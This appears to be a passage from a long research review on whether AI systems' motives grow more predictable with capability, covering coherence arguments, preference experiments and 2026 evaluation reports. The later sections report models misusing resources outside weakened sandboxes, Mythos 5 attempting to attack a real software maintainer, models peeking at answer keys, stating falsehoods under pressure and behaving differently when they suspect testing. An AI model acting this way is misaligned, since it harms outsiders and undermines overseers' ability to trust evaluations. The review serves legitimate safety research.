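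In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day but doesn't press it. The next day she no longer has the goal, so she stops painting. On their view, she never fails to pursue a goal while she has it.

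In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic used this example to argue that Marian's decision not to press the button is irrational, because pressing it is a necessary step towards a goal she still has. The critic assumes that she should judge future outcomes by her current goal, as a realistic agent does. Southan denies that instrumental rationality requires this, but accepts that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons. How people will build these systems matters more to a forecaster than whether Marian is irrational.

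### Money pumps and coherence

Another argument says that capable agents will at least have consistent preferences:

1. If an agent doesn't act as though it maximises expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss.
2. A sufficiently capable agent won't be open to such losses, because they would interfere with acting competently.
3. So a sufficiently capable agent will act as though it maximises expected utility.

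An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. An agent maximises expected utility if it always picks the action with the highest expected utility.

The standard illustration of the first premise is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, strongly enough to pay 1 coin for each swap. It starts with A and 10 coins:

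| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Coins left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A | 10 |
| 1 | A and 1 coin | B | 9 |
| 2 | B and 1 coin | C | 8 |
| 3 | C and 1 coin | A | 7 |

An agent with good A and 10 coins prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay 1 coin for each swap to a good it prefers. After three swaps it has A again but is 3 coins poorer, and a trader can repeat the cycle until the agent's money runs out. If the agent preferred C to A instead, it would pay for the first two swaps and then stop, with 8 coins and C, its favourite good. No utility function fits the cyclic preferences, because it would need U(B) > U(A), U(C) > U(B) and U(A) > U(C), which together imply U(A) > U(A).

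The philosopher Adam Bales argues that the case for expected-utility maximisation fails as stated. One weakness is that an agent can be exploitable without anyone exploiting it. Bostrom made a similar point about agents whose beliefs break the rules of probability. A clever bookmaker could offer them bets that guarantee a loss, but they lose little if they never meet such a bookmaker or have a policy of not betting. They may also save the effort of making all their beliefs consistent.

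An agent could also protect itself without changing its preferences. The agent in the table could adopt a rule never to pay for something it has already given up. It would then refuse the third swap and keep C and 8 coins, although it still prefers A to C. This pump works only on agents with cyclic preferences. An agent that can't compare a piano with a holiday has incomplete preferences, but it loses nothing by declining to swap one for the other.

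Even if the argument worked, we would learn little from it about what the agent wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that, leaving self-modification aside, any pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, namely one that assigns maximum utility to following that pattern. Bales likewise concludes that clarifying what sort of goals, if any, an AI is likely to develop sometimes matters more than modelling its decision procedure.

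Coherence would still help someone who can observe an agent's choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs. If the agent's preferences are transitive, an observer can infer all 45 preferences from nine comparisons between neighbours in its ranking, but if they follow no pattern, the observer has to check every pair.

### Learning that leaves a goal without a clear meaning

An agent may also find that its goal no longer makes sense. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers agents whose designers define a goal in terms of the agent's ontology, its account of what the world contains. A powerful agent will probably replace that account as it learns. If the new account doesn't include the things the goal referred to, the agent must translate its goal, and people may not foresee how it will do so. LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* compares this to a believer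 who loses faith in God and has to rebuild the motives that depended on it.

Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. An AI with the goal of storing as much caloric as possible might learn that there is no such fluid. It could then aim for the highest temperature or for the most thermal energy. These are different goals, since a lukewarm swimming pool contains far more thermal energy than a cup of boiling water.

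De Blanc proposes matching each state x in the new account with a state φ(x) in the old one that responds to the agent's actions in a similar way. The new utility function is then U′(x) = U(φ(x)). Designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's perceptions, since the possible perceptions stay the same. But people usually care about the world outside the agent, and the agent's perceptions are only a proxy for that world.

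Many goals would probably survive changes in an agent's ontology. For example, people still wanted tables after learning that tables are mostly empty space. The danger is greatest for abstract goals, where several translations into the new ontology seem reasonable but lead to different actions. A limited controller whose ontology never changes would avoid this danger, but de Blanc notes that such an agent is not very powerful.

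### Convergence on moral truth

Some philosophers think that reflection would lead intelligent agents towards the same moral goals. Häggström lists three things that would have to be true:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three claims. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the probability that there are objective moral truths at about 85%. But the case for optimism requires all three claims to be true. If the other two each had a probability of 0.5, and all three were independent, the chance of all three being true would be 0.85 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 21%.

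Convergence on moral truth would help forecasters only if they knew what that truth was, and acting on it might harm people. Häggström notes that if only pleasure mattered, a superintelligence that acted morally might convert human beings into matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström treating an agent's changing goal as a path and asking where such paths can end. The goal can be compared to a ball on a surface. If orthogonality holds, the surface is flat, and the ball stays where the agent's makers put it. If every agent converges on one morality, the surface is a bowl, and the ball rolls to the bottom from any starting point. The goal might also settle at one of several end points, like a ball in an egg box, or it might never stop changing.

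If greater intelligence leaves an agent's motives unchanged, someone who knows its starting motives can easily predict its later ones. If greater intelligence leads all agents to the same motives, a forecaster only needs to know what those are. But if agents can settle into one of several sets of motives depending on where they start, a small mistake about the starting motives can lead to a completely wrong forecast. Nobody has shown which of these possibilities describes AI systems.

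### Unforeseen proxies from training

Yudkowsky and Soares think developers don't even know what motives an AI starts with. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from their book's online supplement, explains why the proxies that training instils could diverge from its target as systems improve. Greater intelligence and better technology create new options, and goals that led to the same behaviour during training may lead to different choices among those options. So nobody can tell from the training target what a highly capable system will want.

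Yudkowsky and Soares's main example from current AI is flattery. They think language models have mostly learned "do what makes people say you helped" rather than "do what helps people". Developers often train models on people's approval of the models' answers, and that data fits both goals.

A more capable agent may act in ways that its past behaviour didn't predict, even if its goal hasn't changed, because it can think of new options. Suppose an AI tutor trained on its pupils' ratings can choose from three lessons, and the lesson pupils like best also teaches them the most. Choosing that lesson doesn't show whether the tutor wants pupils to learn or to be pleased. A more capable tutor might think of a fourth option, giving pupils the exam answers. If it did this, observers would learn that it wanted to please pupils, which may have been its goal all along.

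One good reply is that training makes some goals much more likely than others. Chatbots trained on approval have learned to flatter users, which is close to being helpful, but nobody has found one that wanted something unrelated, such as to count sand. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that theory had predicted this failure for decades, so at least some proxy goals are foreseeable. They could answer that even a slightly wrong goal may be disastrous in a very powerful system, but that wouldn't make the error less predictable.

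Second, a more capable learner might acquire the intended goal directly. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that squirrels evolved an urge to hoard nuts because their ancestors had to survive winter before they could understand what winter was. A language model, by contrast, may already have a good understanding of what "helpful" means before its developers train it to be helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the training data would be ambiguous even for a system that understood both the intended goal and a proxy for it. They are right, but greater capability would still remove one of the two causes of proxies they describe, which is the learner's inability to understand the intended goal.

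An agent with low capability can still pursue proxies. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water, and Yudkowsky and Soares cite studies in which beavers ignored visible leaks that researchers had silenced. A limited controller trained in the usual way could have the same kind of flaw, and might be less able than a more capable system to notice it.

### Which way the arguments point

The arguments differ on whether motives become more or less predictable as capability rises, and most of them depend on a further condition:

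| Argument | Effect of greater capability on predictability | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonality | None implied | – |
| Instrumental convergence | Means become more predictable; final goals don't | The final goal takes continuing work in the world |
| Goal preservation | Future goals become more predictable from present ones | The agent judges the future by its present goal |
| Coherence | Preferences become easier to infer from a few choices | Capable agents do become coherent |
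| Ontological crises | Goals become less predictable | The old goal has several reasonable translations |
| Moral convergence | Goals become more predictable | Häggström's three claims are true and the forecaster knows the moral truth |
| Training proxies | Goals become harder to infer from the training target | New options separate the proxy from the target |

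## Experiments on whether larger AI models behave more consistently

If capable agents become coherent, observers can learn their preferences from a few choices. Money-pump arguments don't show that they do, so since 2023 several groups of researchers have tested this experimentally. Their results conflict, partly because they measured different things.

### A survey of crows, companies and AI models

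In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. To test it, he recruited 14 scientists with experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entities in all, made up of AI models, living things, well-known people and organisations. Five raters then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell the raters his hypothesis.

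The more intelligent the first group ranked an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to rank it. The pattern held among living creatures, among organisations and among AI models. Raters also thought AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The coherence ranking is the weak point. The raters broadly agreed about which entities were intelligent, but Sohl-Dickstein reported that their judgements of coherence "differ wildly". The wording of his question may partly explain this, since it asked both whether an entity pursues a single fixed goal and whether it avoids undermining itself. For example, a company that sells books, rents out computers and makes films has no simple goal, but its divisions may work together well.

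Sohl-Dickstein also suggested that crows might be just as coherent as sea anemones, and seem less coherent only because people understand fewer of their actions. In that case his survey is poor evidence about coherence, but some evidence that people find the motives of intelligent creatures harder to work out.

A less coherent agent can still be more effective. Sohl-Dickstein proposed that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with 10 units of capability that applies 90% of them coherently has 9 effective units, while one with 100 units that applies half of them coherently has 50.

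### Choices between pairs of outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion by studying the choices of language models directly. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. A model's answer can depend on the order of the options, so they asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

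To turn these choices into utilities, they assumed that the value a model places on outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If a single set of averages and variances predicts a model's choices well, the choices fit one consistent ranking.

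The fit improved steadily with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Preference cycles also became rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes for the largest models. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of these groups, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models acted on their rankings when they could answer freely. One question asked which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but predictions based on the models' utilities would still have been wrong just under 40% of the time.

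Larger models' utilities also resembled each other more closely. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train them on much the same data. If the trend continues, a forecaster could learn something about a new model's preferences by studying existing models.

### Bias and variance in models' errors

Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues then tested the hot mess theory on AI models. They measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Their tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 attempts at each one.

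Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding was that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning. Models reason for longer on hard questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer than median reasoning had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although the two groups were similarly accurate.

That comparison rules out the simplest alternative explanation, but critics proposed another. For some questions, short arguments may be able to make only one answer plausible, while long arguments can make several plausible. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model.

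The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues tested several sizes of Qwen3, a family of language models, and sorted questions by difficulty, measured by how long the largest version reasoned about them. As the models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy.

They found a clearer trend in an artificial task. An optimiser is a procedure that moves step by step towards the best value of some quantity. Hägele and colleagues wrote one that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface

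f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b)

where b is the lowest point and A sets how steep the bowl is in each direction. They trained small language-model-like networks to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position, and then let each network find its own way down. Larger networks got closer to the bottom, but their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues inferred that the networks learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it reliably.

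If future AI systems resemble these networks, their failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. They add that a system could still coherently pursue a badly chosen goal that its developers trained into it.

Variance is easier to reduce than bias, because averaging several independent attempts divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. Suppose a model's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 4, so its error-incoherence is 4/5, or 0.8. If it averages eight attempts, its variance falls to 0.5 and its error-incoherence to 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. This works for exam questions, but an AI can't average actions it has already taken, such as sending emails.

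### What critics objected to

Critics complained that Hägele and colleagues had stressed the results that fitted the hot mess theory, even though error-incoherence had stayed level or fallen in most of their comparisons between model sizes. Critics also doubted that the artificial task had much to do with motives. The small networks missed the bottom of the bowl because they lacked skill, so their errors may be a poor guide to how a skilful system with the wrong goal would behave.

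Another dispute was over a theoretical argument by Hägele and colleagues. They point out that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that some rule takes it from each state to the next, and that almost none of the possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal. One critic replied that almost none of them write grammatical English either, yet developers have trained models to do that. The reply seems right, so the argument supports only the weaker claim that developers have to work to make a model a coherent optimiser. Developers are already working hard to build models that can finish long tasks.

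After the criticism, Hägele and colleagues revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". They also explain there that they wanted to know what errors look like, not how often they occur. They still hold that making models larger won't by itself remove the variance from the models' errors.

### Measuring the same answers again

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, went back to the original data and found a problem in the measure itself. For a multiple-choice question, let g be the share of attempts that give the correct answer, and m the share that give the model's most common answer. Leaving out a constant factor that cancels, the parts of the error are approximately

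error = 1 − g

bias² = m − g

variance = 1 − m

Two models that each depart from their usual answer once in nine attempts can have very different error-incoherence. Suppose the first model answers correctly 8 times out of 9. Its most common answer is the correct one, so m and g are both 8/9. Its bias is zero and its variance equals its error, so its error-incoherence is 1.0, the highest possible. Suppose the second model gives the same wrong answer 8 times out of 9 and the correct answer once. Then m is 8/9 and g is 1/9, so its error-incoherence is (1/9)/(8/9), or 0.125.

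Graham and colleagues ran the original code on these and two other made-up sets of nine answers:

| Nine answers (A is correct) | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| A eight times, B once | 1.000 |
| A four times, B three times, C twice | 0.997 |
| A, B and C three times each | 0.940 |
| A once, B eight times | 0.125 |

A model that is nearly always right therefore scores higher than one that spreads its answers evenly.

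The problem also arises with whole sets of questions, where the score is roughly the number of attempts that depart from the model's usual answer, divided by the number that are wrong. For example, two models might each attempt ten questions ten times. The small one always gives the same wrong answer to five questions, and gets each of the others right six times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer 20 times and is wrong 70 times, so it scores 20/70, or 0.29. The large one always answers five questions correctly, and gets each of the others right eight times out of ten. It departs from its usual answer 10 times, and those are its only errors, so it scores 1.0. The large model is more accurate and changes its answer half as often, but has the higher error-incoherence.

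Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the original answers from three families of models:

- how widely the answers spread over the options
- how often two attempts at the same question disagree
- how often an attempt departs from the model's usual answer
- how often a model gets a question wrong that it usually gets right

On the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, all four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. They also fell on a set of difficult science questions.

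Error-incoherence can be high even when a model always makes the same mistake. In the first row of the table, a model that gave the right answer 800 times in 900 attempts and answer B the other 100 times would score 1.0. One could defend that score on the grounds that a mistake made once in nine attempts isn't a habit. But a system that sabotaged one job in nine, always in the same way, would then also count as a hot mess.

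The new analysis weakens the finding about long reasoning much less. The flaw raises the error-incoherence scores of accurate models, and models are less accurate on the questions they reason about longest. If the flaw caused the result, error-incoherence should fall on those questions, but it rises.

### Varied answers that are not contradictions

Variation in a model's answers is an imperfect sign of incoherence, because a coherent agent's answers can vary too. Graham and colleagues discuss two reasons why, ambiguity and indifference.

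A well-informed person can give different answers to an ambiguous question without changing her beliefs. Asked whether football is popular in America, she might say yes on Monday, thinking of the American game, and no on Tuesday, thinking of soccer. Ambiguity can also make a model seem to have a motive. Some models resisted shutdown, but this resistance largely disappeared after researchers made the instructions clearer.

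Indifference matters most when a choice is forced. A diner who doesn't care whether she has peas or beans will still name one if the waiter insists, and may name the other next time. Some of the preferences that Mazeika and colleagues measured may reflect the same indifference. Graham and colleagues report that when Khan (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, added a neutral option to such choices, GPT-4o picked it every time.

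Graham and colleagues therefore wrote 175 short questions with one clear reading, where the answer either matters a great deal or is obvious. One example is whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times and let it answer in its own words, so that it could answer that it had no preference. Another AI model then grouped the 20 answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from different groups.

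They scored each question by its entropy,

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all 20 answers are compatible, H is 0. If they split evenly between two positions, H is about 0.69, and if all 20 contradict each other it is about 3.

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged only 0.06. All 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the models rarely contradict themselves on simple, important matters, but it doesn't show that they are coherent in general. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that developers probably train models on similar questions, which would favour the standard versions.

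They also tested versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained further on narrow, unusual material, often to study how misaligned AI might behave. These versions contradicted themselves much more than the ordinary model. Asked 20 times who it was, the ordinary GPT-4.1 took the same position every time, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Another version, trained on facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often claimed to be the chancellor of Germany, and was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked who *they* were.

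The Hitler version scored 95% on a standard test of school mathematics, and the ordinary model scored 94%. Two models of the same size can therefore be equally capable, at least at mathematics, while one is much less consistent, so consistency evidently depends on training as well as capability. These models are also doubtful stand-ins for an AI that steadily pursues a bad goal, since they don't steadily pursue any goal.

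### Making one of the options better

A model can rank a fixed list of outcomes consistently and still respond oddly when one of them changes. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*, using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list. For example, a model that prefers a decent generator to a week's holiday should also prefer an excellent generator to the same holiday.

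They built 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. For each ladder and alternative, this gave seven probabilities of choosing the ladder's outcome, p₁ to p₇. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome because it has improved, so the probabilities should satisfy

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

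Ajayi and colleagues called this strict monotonicity, and scored each model by how often it held. They tested several models both with and without a period of written reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
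| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5, and helped the smallest GPT-5.4 model most. Larger models did not reliably do better. The middle GPT-5.4 model beat the largest one with or without reasoning, and Ministral, with only three billion parameters, scored 58.2% without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make the small model more coherent than the larger one.

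When the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time on average. The reversals appeared when they compared each version with something else.

Strict monotonicity is a harsh test, though, because a single small dip counts as a failure. If a model had a 95% chance of getting each of the six steps right, independently of the others, it would pass only about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). The best GPT-5.4 result is therefore what one would expect from a model that gets one step in twenty wrong. Ajayi and colleagues also found that a rising curve fitted the models' choices well overall. Some of the failures may involve neighbouring versions that the models could barely tell apart.

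These results conflict with Mazeika's less than they first appear to. Larger models seem to rank a fixed list of outcomes more consistently, but that doesn't mean they have general values that they apply consistently to new cases. Consistency in new cases matters more for predicting motives, because nobody can ask a model about every outcome in advance.

Hägele and colleagues also found that allowing a model more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models. Error-incoherence was higher when a model reasoned for unusually long of its own accord. These findings are compatible. A student may do better with an extra hour in an exam, even though she takes longest on the questions she is least sure about.

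### Preferences that change with the task

Real users rarely ask a model to choose between two outcomes for no reason. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) therefore placed these choices inside ordinary writing tasks, such as a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models.

The broad order of outcomes stayed the same across these changes, but the exchange rates between outcomes varied. Trhlik and colleagues calculated, for example, how many lives in one region a model would trade for one in another, and found that such rates shifted between contexts by a median factor of 2.47. A model that traded ten lives for one in a news article might trade about 25 for one, or only four, in a school essay.

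The most capable of the five models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to context. Its choices about countries differed significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons between pairs of contexts, versus 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model. This is some support for the idea that more capable models are harder to predict, but the models came from different developers, so the effect of capability can't be separated from the effects of their other differences.

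Preferences that change with context can still be predictable. Compared with its own average across contexts, each of the five models shifted towards countries of the Global South when it wrote video scripts, and towards the Global North when it had no writing task. A forecaster who knew the task could allow for that shift. It is risky, though, to measure a model's preferences in one setting and assume that they hold in another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) likewise reports that the preferences researchers obtain depend on how they ask. It adds that people are inconsistent too, so a fair test would compare models with the people they stand in for.

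### Preferences that don't affect the work

Even a stable preference might not influence what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models the same way Mazeika and colleagues had. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for checking, so the models were very coherent by that standard.

They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others low. AI judges compared the entries without knowing which outcome was tied to each.

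The entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. But the models could do better work. When Zhou and Ackerman simply told them it was important to perform well, their entries won 76.8% of the time.

This is strong evidence that these preferences don't act as incentives, at least for writing. Developers may have trained models to do equally good work whoever benefits. This can't fully explain the result, since the models did worse work when the sponsor's cause was plainly harmful. But in most cases, a model that ignored such incentives would be behaving as its developers hoped.

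Preferences may have more effect when the task is itself a choice. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but did not reliably predict how well they performed tasks. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) describes tests in which models chose between actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. Watching a model make decisions of the relevant kind is therefore a better way to forecast its conduct than asking what it prefers.

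A model's behaviour can also change while its goals stay the same. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rejected answers from Google's language model Gemma 3 27B. The model's assigned task stayed the same, but it expressed more frustration and became more likely to break rules, looking at an answer key 38 percentage points more often. If results like this hold up, knowing all of a model's goals would not be enough to predict what it will do.

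### Consistent choices and unforeseen goals

Even if larger models were more consistent on every measure, their developers might not know in advance what the models would consistently choose. Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o's choices about saving lives in different countries and estimated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that it might deny such favouritism if asked directly.

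The neutral-option result and the shifting exchange rates are good reasons to doubt that GPT-4o has a settled aim of favouring Japan. But the example shows that a model's choices can fit a utility function well and still reflect preferences its trainers did not intend. High consistency is useful once someone has measured a model's preferences in the situations that matter, but it doesn't help anyone predict, before training, which preferences the model will acquire.

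Consistency could also make an unwanted preference harder to remove. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more averse to reversals of their strongest preferences. This fits the argument that capable agents protect their goals, but it is evidence only about what the models said they preferred. Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show current models resisting actual changes.

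The experiments give designers of limited controllers reason not to simply use a smaller language model, because they don't suggest that reducing a model's size reliably steadies its goals. Small models formed more preference cycles and gave more varied answers on Graham's four measures. In the ladder study, size was a poor guide to consistency. In the study of writing tasks, however, the smallest model was the least sensitive to context.

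Developers can train models for consistency directly by rewarding them for behaving the same way when only an irrelevant detail of the request changes. Jhaveri and colleagues note that this training can reinforce harmful traits as well as beneficial ones.

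## What has been observed in the most capable AI models

Most laboratory tests of consistency use short questions. In 2026, developers and government evaluators published reports on how the most capable models behave during long tasks with real tools, including cases in which models did things nobody had authorised. The reports show no steady increase in how much each new generation surprises its testers. We would expect such an increase if motives became less predictable as capability rose. They also show that newer models increasingly suspect they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

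### Unauthorised actions in successive models

AI agents usually work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests what a model does when its sandbox is faulty. The test, Siren, gives the model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside it that would help the model finish. Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The instructions may stress urgency, but they never give the model permission to leave the sandbox.

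杨 also reports how often each model misused outside resources, that is, used them without reasonable authorisation. The rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for its successor, Mythos 5.1, but only 0.6% to 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and the even more capable Mythos 5.2. The newest models still tried to reach outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of scenarios but rarely went on to misuse what they found.

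The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, compared models from two developers after an incident in July 2026. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 tried to attack the maintainer of a real software project unrelated to the test. AISI had given the model internet access and switched off its usual safeguards. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), AISI reported that the attempt caused no real harm. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

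Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often eight models would attempt a similar attack on outsiders:

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it attempted the attack |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
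| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

Capability alone did not predict a model's place in the table. The rate rose with capability among OpenAI's models. Among Anthropic's, it rose steeply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 but was 1% or less in the three later models.

Anthropic's own tests did not predict it either. When the company released Mythos 5 in June, it rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but in AISI's scenarios Mythos 5 attempted the attack more than seven times as often. This looks like a real failure of prediction, although the comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic. Opus 4.8 reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs ended early, so its rate might have been higher in a longer test. A general rating of behaviour also would not necessarily predict one narrow kind of misconduct with safeguards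 off.

One kind of misbehaviour can also become rarer while another becomes more common. Mythos 5.1 hardly ever attempted the attack, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often followed instructions to state things it knew were false.

Developers still have to rely partly on the record of earlier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses experience with previous models as one argument that the company's current models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment. It lists as one limitation of this argument that capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

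### What a low rate can mean

Developers change their training methods as they make models more capable, so comparing two generations can't isolate the effect of capability. According to 杨, Anthropic's researchers think that training models to respect boundaries may have reduced the misuse in Siren, but they aren't sure. A cleaner experiment would compare two models that differed only in capability, but developers have little commercial reason to build such a pair at the frontier.

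A model can also score low because it is unable to carry out an attack. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% in AISI's scenarios, but their written reasoning showed different grounds for stopping. Opus 5.5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's score may therefore be weak evidence about its motives.

This suggests that OpenAI's earlier models might already have had the tendency to attack, and that the later ones might just have been better at overcoming the obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain both the rise among OpenAI's models and the one from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. If so, greater capability revealed an existing motive, and someone who had studied the weaker model's reasoning could have anticipated more attacks.

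### Evaluation awareness

A rate may also be low because of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien says a model might exploit this awareness either by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities or by acting safer and more cooperative than it otherwise would.

In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models did this much more often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in 96% of cases. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and said that this makes its real-world behaviour harder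 to predict.

A rough calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that a model behaves well in all 300 runs of a test. If the runs are a fair sample of ordinary use, the testers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 1% of the time. But suppose that it suspected a test in 96% of the runs, and that suspicion always makes it behave well. Then only 12 runs provide any evidence about how it behaves when it suspects nothing. The highest rate of misbehaviour p that still leaves a 5% chance of 12 clean runs is given by

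(1 − p)¹² = 0.05

so p is about 0.22. The same perfect record is now compatible with misbehaviour in more than a fifth of unsuspecting cases.

That calculation is deliberately pessimistic. A model may consider that it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. It might also be just as suspicious in ordinary use, which would make the test representative. The little evidence on this second possibility points against it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that models stated they were in a simulation in only 0.76% of the company's internal traffic.

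When Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits, it found that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of whether suspecting a test made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

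A model may behave better than usual if it thinks someone is checking its conduct, but it may hold back less if it thinks its targets are imaginary. In 89% of its runs in AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. They were, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. However, the attacks still went beyond its instructions, and Mythos 5 had attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated.

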